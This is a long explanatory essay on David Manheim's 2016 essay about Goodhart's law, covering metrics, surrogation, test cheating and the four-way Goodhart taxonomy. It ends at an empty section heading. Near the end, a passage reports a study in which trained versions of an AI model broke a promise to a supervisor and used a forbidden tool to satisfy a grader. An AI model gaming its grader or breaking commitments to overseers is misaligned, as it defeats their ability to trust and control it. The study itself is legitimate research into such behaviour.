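# David Manheim's "Goodhart's Law and Why Measurement Is Hard"

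## The essay and its case for measuring

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody relies on it for control. The British economist Charles Goodhart formulated it in 1975 while working at the Bank of England. People now apply it to school tests, sales bonuses, citation counts and much else outside central banking. In his essay *Goodhart's Law and Why Measurement is Hard*, published on the blog Ribbonfarm on 9 June 2016, David Manheim tries to explain to a general reader why the law holds and why organizations cannot simply respond by giving up numbers.

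Manheim was then working towards a PhD in public policy and decision theory at the Pardee RAND Graduate School, part of the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organization. According to Impactio's *David Manheim*, an online résumé, he was there from September 2012 to December 2017, after three years as a risk analyst at the firm Risk Management Solutions. The Foresight Institute lists infectious disease, flood insurance and terrorist finance among the policy questions he worked on alongside his doctorate. Ribbonfarm was an essay blog that the writer and consultant Venkatesh Rao ran from July 2007 to November 2024. It had guest contributors and covered technology, organizations, decision-making and culture. As suits an essay blog, Manheim argues from examples and other people's books, and reports no data of his own.

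### Goal, measure, metric and proxy

Here, a goal is what the people running a system want from it, such as learning in a school. A measure is a number that describes some part of the system, such as a test score. In Manheim's usage, a measure becomes a metric when somebody starts using it to make decisions or give out rewards. His plainest example is a test score, which is only a measure until a school uses it to decide who graduates. Even if the test stays the same, pupils and teachers then have a reason to want a high score whether or not they care about learning.

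A proxy is a measurable stand-in for a goal that nobody can measure directly. The test score is a proxy for learning even before anyone acts on it. Manheim does not use the word in the essay, but in *Building less-flawed metrics* (2023), a paper of advice for people who design metrics, he gives conference attendance as a proxy for academic contribution.

One proxy can also depend on another. Investors watch bond ratings because they measure the risk of default, and a rating becomes a metric when rules use it to set how much capital a bank must hold. Capital is a measure of solvency, and it too becomes a metric when regulators set a minimum for it. A regulator who wants solvent banks may then be relying on a number two steps away from solvency.

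### The wordings of the law

In the early 1970s central banks began trying to control inflation by managing the money supply. Each country targeted the monetary aggregate (a particular definition of the money supply) that had had the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart attributed some of this to the oil shock and the property boom, but he was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the aggregates the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he proposed as a law that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line", based on limited observation and no deeper theory.

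Looking back, Goodhart gives two reasons to expect such breakdowns. The first is that people under a new control change their behavior because they now gain from meeting the target, which economists know as the core of the Lucas critique. The second, which popular accounts rarely mention, is that the authorities change their behavior too. They want to show that they met the target they announced, so they may hesitate to act when they notice someone manipulating the figure.

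The version most people know is shorter: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote this sentence, though it is often credited to Goodhart. It appears in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), her paper on the audit of British universities. Her example was the upper-second-class degree, which becomes less useful for identifying good students the more everyone expects students to get one. Strathern was following Keith Hoskin, who had extended Goodhart's law from money to measures in general the year before. In 2023, Manheim credited Hoskin with a nearly identical sentence.

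The popular short version of Goodhart's law leaves out part of the original and is false if taken literally. Davies, in the blog post *goodhart as epistemologist*, points out that a thermostat both measures and targets the temperature of a room without making temperature a bad measure. The number of smallpox infections is likewise a very good guide to whether a campaign against smallpox is working. Davies reads Goodhart as making a narrower, more defensible claim about proxies for the hidden internal states of a complex system. A health officer whose job depends on the infection count can still hide cases, and Davies grants that gaming is a wider problem than the one Goodhart described. Goodhart has kept to his original formula, and Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) still write of a statistical regularity in *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning*.

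Manheim writes in the essay, "When a measure becomes a metric, it ceases to be a good measure." He presents this as the typical paraphrase, but the ​usual version says "target" instead of "metric". Three months later, in the sequel *Overpowered Metrics Eat Underspecified Goals*, he admitted that he had "cheated", and in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (2018), written with Scott Garrabrant, he quoted the 1975 sentence in full. The substitution still changes the meaning somewhat, because a target is a level that somebody has to reach, and a metric in Manheim's sense needs no such level. For example, a college that ranks applicants by their scores on the SAT, the American entrance exam, gives them a strong reason to cram even if it never sets a passing mark.

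That wording brings him closer to Donald Campbell, a social scientist who Manheim thinks probably had the idea before Goodhart. Campbell's law is that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The damage therefore grows with the indicator's use and extends to what is being measured, so the school itself gets worse, whereas in Goodhart's case a central bank loses a useful guide.

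### Why measure at all

Manheim opens with a story about his three-year-old son, who wanted to know whether a piece of paper would fit into an envelope. Manheim tried to show him how to measure the width of each and compare the two, but the boy did not follow and found out by trying to put the paper in. Small children can compare two things directly, but people have to learn to compare them using numbers, and Manheim infers that this does not come naturally to adults either.

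Measuring takes effort, so people need a reason to do it. Manheim suggests they may find one where intuition is unreliable, where people cannot trust one another, or where a system is too complicated to understand. People can also use numbers to write rules, which change incentives, often for the better.

Manheim thinks measurement has a good record: "Wherever and whenever metrics proliferated, overall, the world seems to have improved." He cites no country, period or figure in support. The claim may well be true, but metrics spread over the same centuries as sanitation, mass schooling and steam power, and Manheim doesn't show how much of the improvement came from measuring. This gap matters because his case for measuring depends mostly on that claim.

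### Intuition

Manheim begins by noting that people quote the management writer Peter Drucker as saying, "If you can't measure it, you can't manage it." He cites none of Drucker's books for it, and the attribution is doubtful. The line is also wrong as a general rule. Manheim cites Liz Ryan's reply in *Forbes* that most of the important things people manage at work are not measurable, and he adds that people do fine without measuring them.

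Measurements can serve as a check on intuition. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman found that biases systematically distort human decisions, and that people can do better once they move past their first impressions. In one of Manheim's examples, you may feel that Sally is the worst manager on your team, even though her division keeps succeeding and few of her staff leave. Research by Gary Klein, a psychologist who studied firefighters, supports the case for intuition. Klein found that experienced commanders seldom compare options. They recognize a fire as a type they have seen before and act on the first plan that looks workable, a process he called recognition-primed decision making.

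Kahneman and Klein worked through their disagreement about expert intuition in a 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, and agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues about what will happen, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with feedback. Firefighting meets the first condition fairly well, but stock picking and long-term political forecasting do not. They also concluded that experts' confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right, which fits Manheim's advice not to use intuition alone to decide where intuition can be trusted.

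Douglas Hubbard's *How to Measure Anything* argues for measuring more. Hubbard counts even a fuzzy reading as a measurement if you know more afterward, and he typically finds the greatest value in areas where nobody has measured anything before. A measurement is worth taking if the information is worth more than it costs to get. Suppose a company is about to spend $100,000 on a training course that will return $200,000 if it works and nothing if it fails, and the company estimates a 30 percent chance of failure. Going ahead is the better bet, but it carries an expected loss of 0.3 × $100,000, or $30,000, from the cases in which the company should have kept its money. Even a perfect study of the course could be worth no more than that. A rough study that halved the expected loss would be worth $15,000, so the company should buy it for $5,000 but not for $40,000.

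Manheim finds Hubbard persuasive but notes that the argument depends on somebody doing the calculation. People who skip it can easily spend more on a good measurement than they gain over a decent guess. They can also refuse to measure at all because only an imprecise number is available, which is sometimes a much bigger mistake. Manheim admits he has no simple rule.

The calculation also assumes that the trainers will not react to the study, a limit he does not spell out. If they learn that their jobs depend on the result, the $15,000 figure no longer means much. Hubbard's argument therefore supports using measures, but only partly supports using metrics.

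Measuring introduces a new weakness, because people begin to use the number in place of judgment. Manheim mentions people who measure to cover themselves if things go wrong. His favorite example is measurement as "an excuse for doing fun math and coding" when the real work is dealing with people.

### Trust

If a student you have never met says she is the smartest person in her freshman class, you can use her SAT score to judge whether that is plausible instead of taking her word for it. But when John applies for a sales job with impressive statistics about his own record, they help only if you trust him.

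Using a number shifts trust to the people who collected and processed the data. Little trust is needed when outsiders can check both steps. Manheim's example is the Food and Drug Administration, the American drug regulator, which requires companies to run clinical trials and is fond of the slogan "trust, but verify". Much of what organizations want to know is harder to check from outside, and it is difficult to catch someone who has access to the figures and a motive to fudge them. The usual response, which Manheim calls obvious and mediocre, is to choose metrics that are easy to verify over metrics that are useful.

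Ease of collection has the same effect, and Manheim gives examples in the 2023 paper. Nutrition researchers often ask people what they eat, which is cheap but inaccurate and easy to falsify. They could instead measure actual food intake, or the micronutrients in a person's body. The physicist J. E. Hirsch proposed the h-index, on which a scientist scores 20 by having 20 papers with at least 20 citations each. Part of its appeal was that anyone could get it from an existing database. Universities and funders now use it for tenure and grants, and Manheim complains that they chose it largely because the data was available.

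The best remedy Manheim knows comes from standardized testing companies, which limit how much anyone has to trust any one person. Proctors watch the test takers, the graders are anonymous, and the question writers have nothing to gain from anyone's result. The companies keep the questions secret, but they need new ones each year because the secrecy doesn't last.

This costs money, and Manheim concedes that it is not always worth it. In a comment under the essay, Holly Balcom, an analyst who was implementing performance pay for a large group of doctors, described the opposite arrangement. She wrote that doctors had designed the scoring system and that the same doctors immediately set about gaming it, for surprisingly little money. None of them trusted the data. This is one anecdote about people designing the measure they would be judged by. Splitting the roles would have helped, but it would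 have required more staff and procedure, making the system more complex.

### Complexity

Manheim argues that before the modern era, systems could become only as complex as people could understand, and that summaries removed this limit. A manager who reads ten figures a week can run an operation whose details no one could learn in a lifetime. The operation can then grow until hunches and personal acquaintance are no longer useful and nobody can run it without the figures.

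Davies reaches the same conclusion from the manager's side. Unless one person can keep the whole system in their head, somebody has to take measurements and write reports. Some of those reports will be numbers that trigger an investigation when they stray too far from normal. Managing without such numbers is just about possible, but it gets harder as the system grows. One of his readers adds a point from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, that grades, unlike a student's whole portfolio, can be moved between settings and averaged.

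Davies also asks people who support affirmative action in university admissions but oppose quotas how measuring who gets in, and acting when the figures are unsatisfactory, differs from a quota. He says that he is being deliberately annoying and that the argument may not generalize. Still, it challenges Manheim's distinction between a measure and a metric. A number that nobody ever acts on is of little use for running anything, so in a large organization most of the measures worth having will eventually become metrics.

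Someone who sees only the summary does not know what it leaves out. Manheim compares this to reading the blurb instead of the book. Unlike a book, though, an organization changes in response to its summary, because the people in it know which figures their superiors read and adjust their behavior. Manheim traces the resulting failures to lost detail, ignored causes and the habit of mistaking a score for the thing it measures. Managers who notice the distortion still cannot drop the numbers, because the organization has grown too large to run any other way.

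## How a metric comes apart from its goal

A summary can leave out most of a system without doing harm, as long as nobody acts on it. Manheim argues in the Ribbonfarm essay that once somebody does, the lost detail, the ignored causes and the habit of mistaking the score for the goal build on one another. A single number doesn't show causes, and people who mistake it for the goal stop asking about them.

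### Lost dimensions

Manheim's first example, from economics, is dividing g kinds of goods among n people. To describe a division, you list how much of each good each person gets, except for the last person, who takes whatever remains. That takes (n − 1) × g numbers, or 2 × 4 = 8 for three people sharing four goods. Each person also places their own value on the division, which adds n more numbers, here three. Economists then combine these values into a single figure, social utility, and look for the division that maximizes it.

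Very different divisions can get the same score. Say three people rate their satisfaction with one division at 10 each, and with another at 28, 1 and 1. If the economist adds up the ratings, both divisions score 30. Counting only the lowest rating would give these two different scores, but it would give 10, 10 and 10 the same score as 10, 50 and 50.

Manheim jokes that economists ignore a proof that the whole exercise is hopeless, citing Arrow's theorem and its extensions as showing that "there's no way to distribute things fairly". The theorem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951, is about combining individual rankings into a group ranking, not about distribution. Arrow proved that no rule can do this for every possible set of rankings of three or more options while meeting three conditions. If everyone prefers A to B, the group must too. The group's ordering of A and B must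 depend only on how its members order those two, and no single member may always get their way. Majority voting fails, for example, when one voter ranks the options A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the votes don't produce a group ranking.

Fair division is still possible. When one child cuts a cake and the other chooses, neither has a reason to want the other's piece. Economists have also proved that, under standard assumptions about preferences, people who start with equal budgets and trade divisible goods can reach an efficient division in which nobody prefers anyone else's share. Arrow's rule uses only rankings, so his proof no longer applies if you can compare how much different people gain, as the satisfaction ratings assumed. The theorem supports the weaker claim that anyone who combines many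 rankings into one has to give up something reasonable. That is enough for Manheim, who says that systems outside economics usually lack such proofs but still lose dimensions.

Manheim gives a more practical example, a score meant to help reduce reoffending among convicts. He argues that its designers reduced several goals to a metric that left out fairness, which led to racial bias. Two weeks before the essay appeared, the news organization ProPublica had reported on COMPAS, a risk score that courts in Broward County, Florida, used for defendants. Among defendants who went two years without a new charge, COMPAS had rated about 45 percent of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23 percent of white defendants. The company that made COMPAS replied that black and white defendants with the same rating were roughly equally likely to reoffend.

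Two proofs soon showed that both sides could be right, one by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan in 2016 and another published by Alexandra Chouldechova in 2017. An invented example shows how the conflict arises. Two groups have 100 people each, and 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second will reoffend. A score flags 80 percent of the reoffenders in each group, and 80 percent of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. In the first group it therefore flags 40 reoffenders and 10 others, who make up 20 percent of the 50 people who would not reoffend. In the second it flags 16 reoffenders and 4 others, who make up 5 percent of the 80 who would not.

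Chouldechova's formula gives the general relationship:

false alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

Here p is the share of the group who reoffend, v is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and m is the share of reoffenders the score misses. If v and m are the same for both groups but p differs, the false alarm rates must differ too, unless the score never raises a false alarm. Kleinberg and his co-authors reached a similar result for scores that give probabilities instead of flags.

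Manheim is right that a score built only to predict reoffending will not necessarily be fair. But there are several kinds of fairness, and somebody has to choose which to give up, a choice that better data will not settle. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci had argued that Facebook's algorithms are not neutral. Manheim replies that tools are neutral until somebody uses them to pursue a metric, such as user engagement, which led Facebook to favor sensational posts. The risk score complicates this reply because its designers had no neutral metric to choose.

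### Ignored causes

Manheim uses a simple definition of a cause, in which A causes B if B changes when you change A by magic and hold everything else still. He illustrates it with a diagram from course notes by Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University. The diagram shows what affects a student's grades in two consecutive statistics courses, 401 and 402, with an arrow from each cause to whatever it directly affects. An arrow runs from what the student learned in 401 to the grade in 402, because you can't understand the later material without the earlier. No arrow runs from the 401 grade to the 402 grade, and the two rise and fall together because both reflect learning.

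If you only want to predict who will do well in 402, you can ignore the arrows. Manheim thinks 401 grades and a survey of students' interest in statistics would work pretty well. The arrows matter when the department wants to raise 402 grades. Cutting students' workload or teaching 401 better would help, but giving higher marks in 401 would not.

To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, let L be how much a student learned in the first course, out of 100. The grade in the first course is L plus any inflation, and the grade in the second is 20 + 0.8L.

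| | Learning | First grade | Second grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 70 | 70 | 76 |
| Ten points of inflation | 70 | 80 | 76 |
| Ten points of learning | 80 | 80 | 84 |

Without inflation, the department can predict the second grade perfectly by multiplying the first by 0.8 and adding 20. For a student with an inflated 80, the same formula predicts 84, but the student gets 76. This is an example of Goodhart's law, because a statistical regularity broke down when somebody used it for control. Scott Garrabrant, who wrote the 2018 paper with Manheim, named this kind of failure "causal Goodhart" in 2017.

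If every student got the same ten extra points, the department could subtract them and the formula would work again. But if only some teachers inflate grades, an 80 may mean that a student learned 70 or 80 points' worth, and nobody can tell which from the grade.

Manheim claims that a metric with reduced dimensions "always" leaves out causality. That is true of the number, but the person reading it can still take causality into account. A head of department who remembers the diagram can look at the same grades and know that inflating them is pointless. Manheim more or less concedes this when he writes that the gap between a metric and what it measures would do no harm if people kept it in mind constantly. He thinks they fail to do so because they come to treat the metric as the real thing.

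### Mistaking the score for the goal

Reification means treating an abstraction as if it were a real thing. Manheim introduces it with four drawings in which most people see a triangle, a pole, a sphere and some water, none of which is drawn. Gestalt psychologists, who study how people perceive whole shapes, call this effect reification. People find it easier to see an object that isn't there than to leave a pattern unexplained.

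Manheim thinks people make the same mistake with IQ when they treat a test result as a feature of the person. One reader, Max, objected in the comments that the triangle really is there, because it shapes the black figures around it. The objection has some force for IQ too, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The scores therefore reflect something systematic, though psychologists still argue over what it is.

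The Flynn effect is a better example. Average scores on intelligence tests rose by roughly three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century. If the scores were the same thing as intelligence, the average person a century earlier would have had an IQ of about 70 by modern standards, close to the usual threshold for intellectual disability, which is hard to believe. Manheim notes that Wikipedia's article is carefully worded to refer to rising scores, but that readers easily take this to mean rising intelligence.

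Manheim calls the slip fairly harmless because nobody is yet using the number to decide anything. But some American states were using IQ scores in death penalty cases. Florida refused to hear further evidence of intellectual disability from prisoners who scored above 70. The Supreme Court struck down that rule in *Hall v. Florida* (2014), partly because every test score has a margin of error.

This mistake can happen at each step from bond ratings to bank capital to solvency. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American rules generally required a bank to hold $4 of capital against $100 of ordinary home loans. It needed only $1.60 against $100 of securities backed by such loans if a rating agency had given them its top grade. Some discount made sense, because the top-rated securities had first claim on the borrowers' repayments. But the rule relied on the ratings to show how safe the securities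 were, and many ratings turned out to be badly wrong, so a bank could meet its capital requirement and still be close to failing.

Manheim offers no evidence that people in organizations confuse a measure with a goal. Accounting researchers have studied this confusion under the name surrogation. For example, a firm that wants satisfied customers might track a survey score, and its managers might then make decisions as if the score were satisfaction itself. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) ran two experiments, reported in *Lost in Translation*, comparing managers whose pay depended on a single measure of a strategic aim with managers whose pay depended on several. Surrogation was more common with the single measure. They explain this by attribute substitution, the tendency to answer an easy question in place of a hard one.

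*The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation* (Akinyele, 2019) reports a similar online test with 80 people. They played the manager of a city water plant choosing among nine cheaper ways to treat the water, with option 9 the cheapest. All nine met the legal standard, but the options that saved more money made the water worse, which could harm very young, old or sick residents. Half the participants earned a fixed bonus and half earned 20 percent of the savings. The average choice was 4.56 with the fixed bonus and 6.98 with the savings bonus, a gap of about one standard deviation. Whether the city council in the story was rigid or flexible made no significant difference.

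This result is weak evidence of confusion, because people on the savings bonus made more money by choosing worse water. They may have understood the trade-off and taken the cash. A 2024 brain-imaging experiment by Black, Kirwan and colleagues offers more direct evidence about people's thinking. The difference in brain activity between reading about measures and reading about strategic objectives resembled the difference between reading concrete and abstract words. People who took longer and showed more brain activity also surrogated less. This is consistent with surrogation being a mental shortcut, but the study could not show that thinking harder prevented it.

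Some arrangements seem to reduce surrogation. In a follow-up, *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler found that managers surrogated less when they had helped choose the strategy. According to Akinyele's summary, just discussing the strategy was not necessarily enough. *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023) reports that a more flexible measurement system also reduced surrogation when the business environment was changing quickly and an investment meant giving up something else. Surrogation is real, but it varies with how a firm pays and involves its managers, so it is less universal than Manheim suggests.

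### Paying people by the score

Lost dimensions, ignored causes and reification combine when somebody's pay or job depends on the metric. Economists study this as the principal-agent problem. A principal, such as an employer, needs an agent to do work, but the agent has different goals and knows more about what is going on. Manheim credits the economist Stephen Ross with first formalizing a clever solution: paying the agent partly by a measure of success, usually as a bonus on top of a base salary. Because this solution relies on a measure, it brings back all the problems with metrics.

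Manheim's main example is schools. A child's math score depends on math skill, but also on family, health, teaching and practice at taking tests. A school that wants more learning tells its teachers to raise scores, but they can do this without increasing learning. For instance, they can teach pupils to try each answer on a multiple-choice test. A child who knows no algebra can solve 3x + 7 = 22 this way if the choices are 3, 4, 5 and 6, by putting each number into the equation until 5 works.

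Manheim gives no figures for how often this happens. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), the economists Jacob and Levitt estimated how often teachers or administrators cheat on behalf of their pupils, which is a cruder practice. They had every answer that Chicago pupils in grades 3 to 8 gave on the city's annual reading and math tests from 1993 to 2000, and looked for two signs of cheating.

One sign of cheating was a jump in a class's scores that vanished the next year, because the pupils had never learned the material. Jacob and Levitt ranked classes by their gains and calculated r² + (1 − s)², where r is the class's rank this year, from 0 to 1, and s is the rank of the same pupils' gains the year after. A class in the middle both times scores 0.5, while one that goes from the 95th percentile to the 10th scores about 1.71. The other sign was an odd pattern of answers, such as many pupils giving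 the same run of answers, or a class getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

Strange answer patterns and big swings in test scores can each appear by chance. In most classes the two had little to do with each other, but the rate of big swings jumped among the classes with the strangest answers. Jacob and Levitt treated the excess as cheating and, depending on the cutoffs, found it in 3.4 to 5.6 percent of classrooms each year.

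They had good reasons to think this was too low. When they altered real answer sheets to imitate a cheating teacher who corrected six answers for half a class, their method caught fewer than 60 percent of cases. It wrongly flagged a simulated good teacher with the same gains only 2 percent of the time.

The best evidence of cheating came in spring 2002, when Chicago retested more than 100 classrooms a few weeks after the official exam, under conditions that made cheating impossible. The classes most suspected of cheating had gained 28.8 points in reading over the previous year, about twice the city average of 14.3. On the retest, their gain shrank by 16.2 points. In classes with large gains but normal answer patterns, the gain barely changed, from 20.6 points to 21.1.

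Teachers also cheated more when they had more to gain. In 1996 Chicago began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15 percent of their pupils reached the national norm in reading, and it soon stopped promoting pupils in some grades who failed to reach a minimum score. In classes well below average, the two policies raised the chance of cheating on a given test by 0.43 and 0.65 percentage points respectively, from a base of 1.1 percent. Cheating did not change significantly in stronger classes, where the policies posed little threat. Teachers cheated most for pupils slightly below the national norm, whose scores they could most easily raise to the level that counted for probation. They were also less likely to change the answers of pupils whose scores the city left out of its official results.

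These figures cover only one kind of distortion. They would not include coaching in test tricks, and Jacob and Levitt deliberately left out teachers who filled in blank answers at random. The figures also don't show that the policy failed overall, since several earlier studies that Jacob and Levitt cite suggest that holding schools accountable for scores can raise achievement.

The Chicago case fits Manheim's account of causes well, because changing an answer sheet raises the score and teaches the child nothing. It fits reification less well, because a teacher who changes a pupil's answers knows that the pupil has not learned anything. City officials were not necessarily confused either, since they agreed to the retest and used the results to discipline staff. A metric can stop tracking its goal even when everyone involved knows the difference between the two, as long as somebody gains from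 raising the number and has an easier way to do it than the people who set the metric intended.

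## From the essay to four kinds of Goodhart failure

Three months after the essay, Manheim explained more exactly how a metric fails. He wrote in the Ribbonfarm sequel that a metric can be an unbiased estimate of the goal over all possible states of a system and still be biased over the states that people steer towards. Suppose a salesperson can spend the month in four ways, each worth 10 to the company, and the sales metric scores them 7, 9, 11 and 13. The errors average zero, but a salesperson who wants a high score will choose the option scored 13, and the company will overrate the month's work by 3.

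The sequel also introduced the term "regulator" for whoever chooses a metric and acts on it, and Manheim kept using the term. He thanked Abram Demski for starting him on this line of thought. Demski later worked with Scott Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI.

Garrabrant came up with the four categories. In his blog post *Goodhart Taxonomy* (30 December 2017), he argued that Goodhart's law covers at least four mechanisms, which he named regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. His paper with Manheim followed in March 2018, and they revised it in February 2019. Garrabrant wrote in MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, that Manheim had "helped write up my taxonomy". The paper adds the subtypes and most of the formal models. The revised version's seven references don't include either of Manheim's Ribbonfarm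 pieces.

Manheim and Garrabrant keep the essay's distinction between a measure and a metric. Each possible state of a system has a goal value, G, and a score on the metric, M. The regulator cannot act on G directly, so he allows only states whose M meets a cutoff. A Goodhart effect occurs when this kind of pressure breaks the statistical relationship between M and G.

### Regressional

In the simplest model, M = G + noise. A high score usually reflects some luck as well as a high goal value, so anyone who picks high scorers also picks lucky ones. Suppose G and the noise are independent and follow normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected goal value for a given score is then

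E(G | M) = M × var(G) / (var(G) + var(noise)) = M/2

A score of 4 therefore implies an expected goal value of 2, even though nobody has cheated and the system has not changed. Garrabrant gives the example of picking basketball players by height. Height helps, but he says the best player is only 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a random seven-footer would probably be worse.

Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental Goodhart effect because every inexact metric has it. Garrabrant also calls it the most benign. A score of 6 still implies a better outcome than a score of 4, by 3 to 2, so the regulator should still choose the highest score but expect the outcome to fall short of it. He can find out what he got by taking a second measurement with independent errors, much as Chicago did when it retested its suspicious classrooms.

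In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) consider this the easiest kind to beat: "just use Bayes!" That means adjusting each score for how noisy it is, which can change the choice when some scores are noisier than others. A score of 3 whose noise has a variance of only 0.25 implies an expected goal value of 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, more than the 2 implied by the noisier score of 4. The adjustment requires knowing what the noise is like. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that pushing a metric too far can harm the goal when the errors are long-tailed.

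### Extremal

Extremal failures happen when a relationship that holds for ordinary cases breaks down for extreme ones. Height usually helps in basketball, but it would not have made Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, good at the game. He reached 8 feet 11 inches because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. One is an insufficient model, a simplification that works only in the range where somebody tested it. If x bags of fertilizer produce 10x − 0.5x² tons of grain, one bag produces 9.5 tons and two produce 18, so a farmer might settle on a rule of ten tons a bag. For 20 bags the rule predicts 200 tons, but the farmer gets nothing. With one or two bags, the squared term was too small to notice. The same mistake happens when a machine learning system fits too simple a curve to its data.

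The other is a change of regime, where the relationship changes at some point. For instance, let G equal M up to a score of 10, and M − 8 above it. A score of 10 is worth 10, but a score of 11 is worth only 3, and the regulator needs more than 18 to do better than he did at 10. The farmer could have found the squared term by measuring more carefully, but no amount of data from scores below 10 would reveal this drop. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is wind speed, which changes with height differently above the atmospheric boundary layer, the air closest to the ground.

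Garrabrant shows that selection can also backfire without a sudden drop. In his example, a proxy and a goal tend to rise together, but the only possible combinations lie within a circle centered on the average. The highest proxy value in a small sample will usually come with an above-average goal value. In an enormous sample, it will lie at the far edge of the circle, where the proxy is at its maximum and the goal is only average.

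### Causal

A regulator can cause regressional and extremal failures just by selecting among existing cases. A causal failure requires an intervention, an action that changes something in the system. Someone who takes up basketball to grow taller, because players are tall, makes this mistake, but a film director who looks for tall extras at a basketball court does not. By Garrabrant's test, a failure is causal if it disappears when you look for high-scoring cases instead of creating them.

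The paper distinguishes three places where a regulator can intervene. The first is a shared cause of the metric and the goal. Suppose the metric and the goal each equal this cause, X, plus independent noise, and X and both noises have variance 1. The correlation between metric and goal is then 0.5, but it falls to zero if the regulator sets X to the same value everywhere. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills, after which two tests predict each other less well. The pupils may still be better off, but the regulator can no longer use the metric as a guide to what to do next.

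He can also intervene on an intermediary between the goal and the metric. Some Chicago teachers did this by changing pupils' answers, which come between learning and scores. Finally, he can change the metric itself, as when a teacher alters grades. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation.

They write that causal failures do not require the regulator to misunderstand anything. Someone who uses wind-speed readings to choose sites for windmills will slow the wind by building them, however good the readings were. Yet in a follow-up post, *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* (2018), Manheim calls the causal kind "always a mistake of understanding". The later statement seems more accurate about the harm. Once the windmills are built, the old readings no longer match the wind, whether or not the builder foresaw this, but a builder who fully understood the effect would have allowed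 for the lost wind.

### Adversarial

Adversarial failures involve agents who know which metric the regulator is using. For example, aspiring professional basketball players might lie about their height. Garrabrant thinks adversarial failure is the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law. In the paper, he and Manheim distinguish agents who exploit the regulator's choices from agents who respond to an incentive the regulator has given them.

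Their model of the first case, which they name after Campbell's law, has two lines:

regulator's metric = regulator's goal + X

agent's metric = agent's goal × X

For example, a buyer might score bids in a way that favors polish, which is X. A supplier has drafted four bids, one for each combination of polished or shabby and profitable or unprofitable for the supplier. The supplier submits only the polished, profitable bid and the shabby, unprofitable one. Half of the submitted bids are profitable, the same share as among the drafts, but the buyer prefers polish and picks the profitable one. Manheim and Garrabrant write that the agent's metric has no correlation with the agent's goal until the regulator makes his selection. Their formula allows X to have any average, but their claim holds only if the average is zero.

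Manheim and Garrabrant call the second case a cobra effect, after a story that British authorities in colonial India "supposedly" paid a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding them. In their model, the incentive adds the regulator's metric to the agent's existing goals. The agent then looks for a cause of the metric that the regulator overlooked, such as breeding. Some cobra effects need only selection. For example, a school paid for high average scores could turn away weak applicants, which raises the average without changing any child's score.

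In 2017 Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example of the causal kind, because most AI systems did not act in settings where it would be a problem. Manheim expected such mistakes to appear once people fully deployed AI systems. A study of AI training now comes close to an example. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) examined versions of OpenAI's model o3 from several stages of reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's outputs and training reinforces whatever scores well. None had had safety training. The researchers trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another copy on documents with these preferences swapped. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool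 that it needed for a coding task. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports that a late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9 percent if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty, compared with 40 and 24 percent for an early version. In separate tests of coding style, the late version also followed the grader more overall, but the evidence was mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks. The grader's verdict is an intermediary between good work and reward, so getting a good verdict without doing good work resembles a causal failure. But the developers also gave the model an incentive, so the case is at least as much a cobra effect.

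### Where the essay fits

Manheim and Garrabrant do not match the essay's mechanisms to their four kinds, so any matching is an interpretation. Grade inflation fits best, because it is metric manipulation and their paper uses almost the same example. Paying agents by a metric produces cobra effects. Ross's base salary plus bonus has the same form as the paper's model, which adds the metric to what the agent already wanted. Teaching pupils to try every answer exploits a cause of high scores that the school overlooked.

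The lost dimensions described in the Ribbonfarm essay contribute to two of the four kinds of Goodhart failure. If a score leaves out something that varies independently of everything else, the omission acts like noise and makes regressional failures worse. If the missing factor matters mainly at the extremes, the omission causes extremal failures. For example, a school that judges homework policy by test scores alone can safely ignore children's sleep when they have half an hour of homework a night, but not when they have five hours.

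Reification has no counterpart among the four failures. The regulator in the paper uses M only because he cannot act on G, and all four failures can happen to him even though he never mistakes one for the other. Reification may therefore be better understood as a reason people fail to notice or correct these problems than as a separate way for a metric to fail.

Random error is central to the paper but nearly absent from the essay, where Manheim mentions imprecise measurements only when he asks whether they are worth taking. In the paper's regressional model, the top scorer will tend to disappoint even in a simple system full of honest people. A reader of the essay might miss this, because the failures it describes come from complexity and from people's responses.

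### Disputes over the categories

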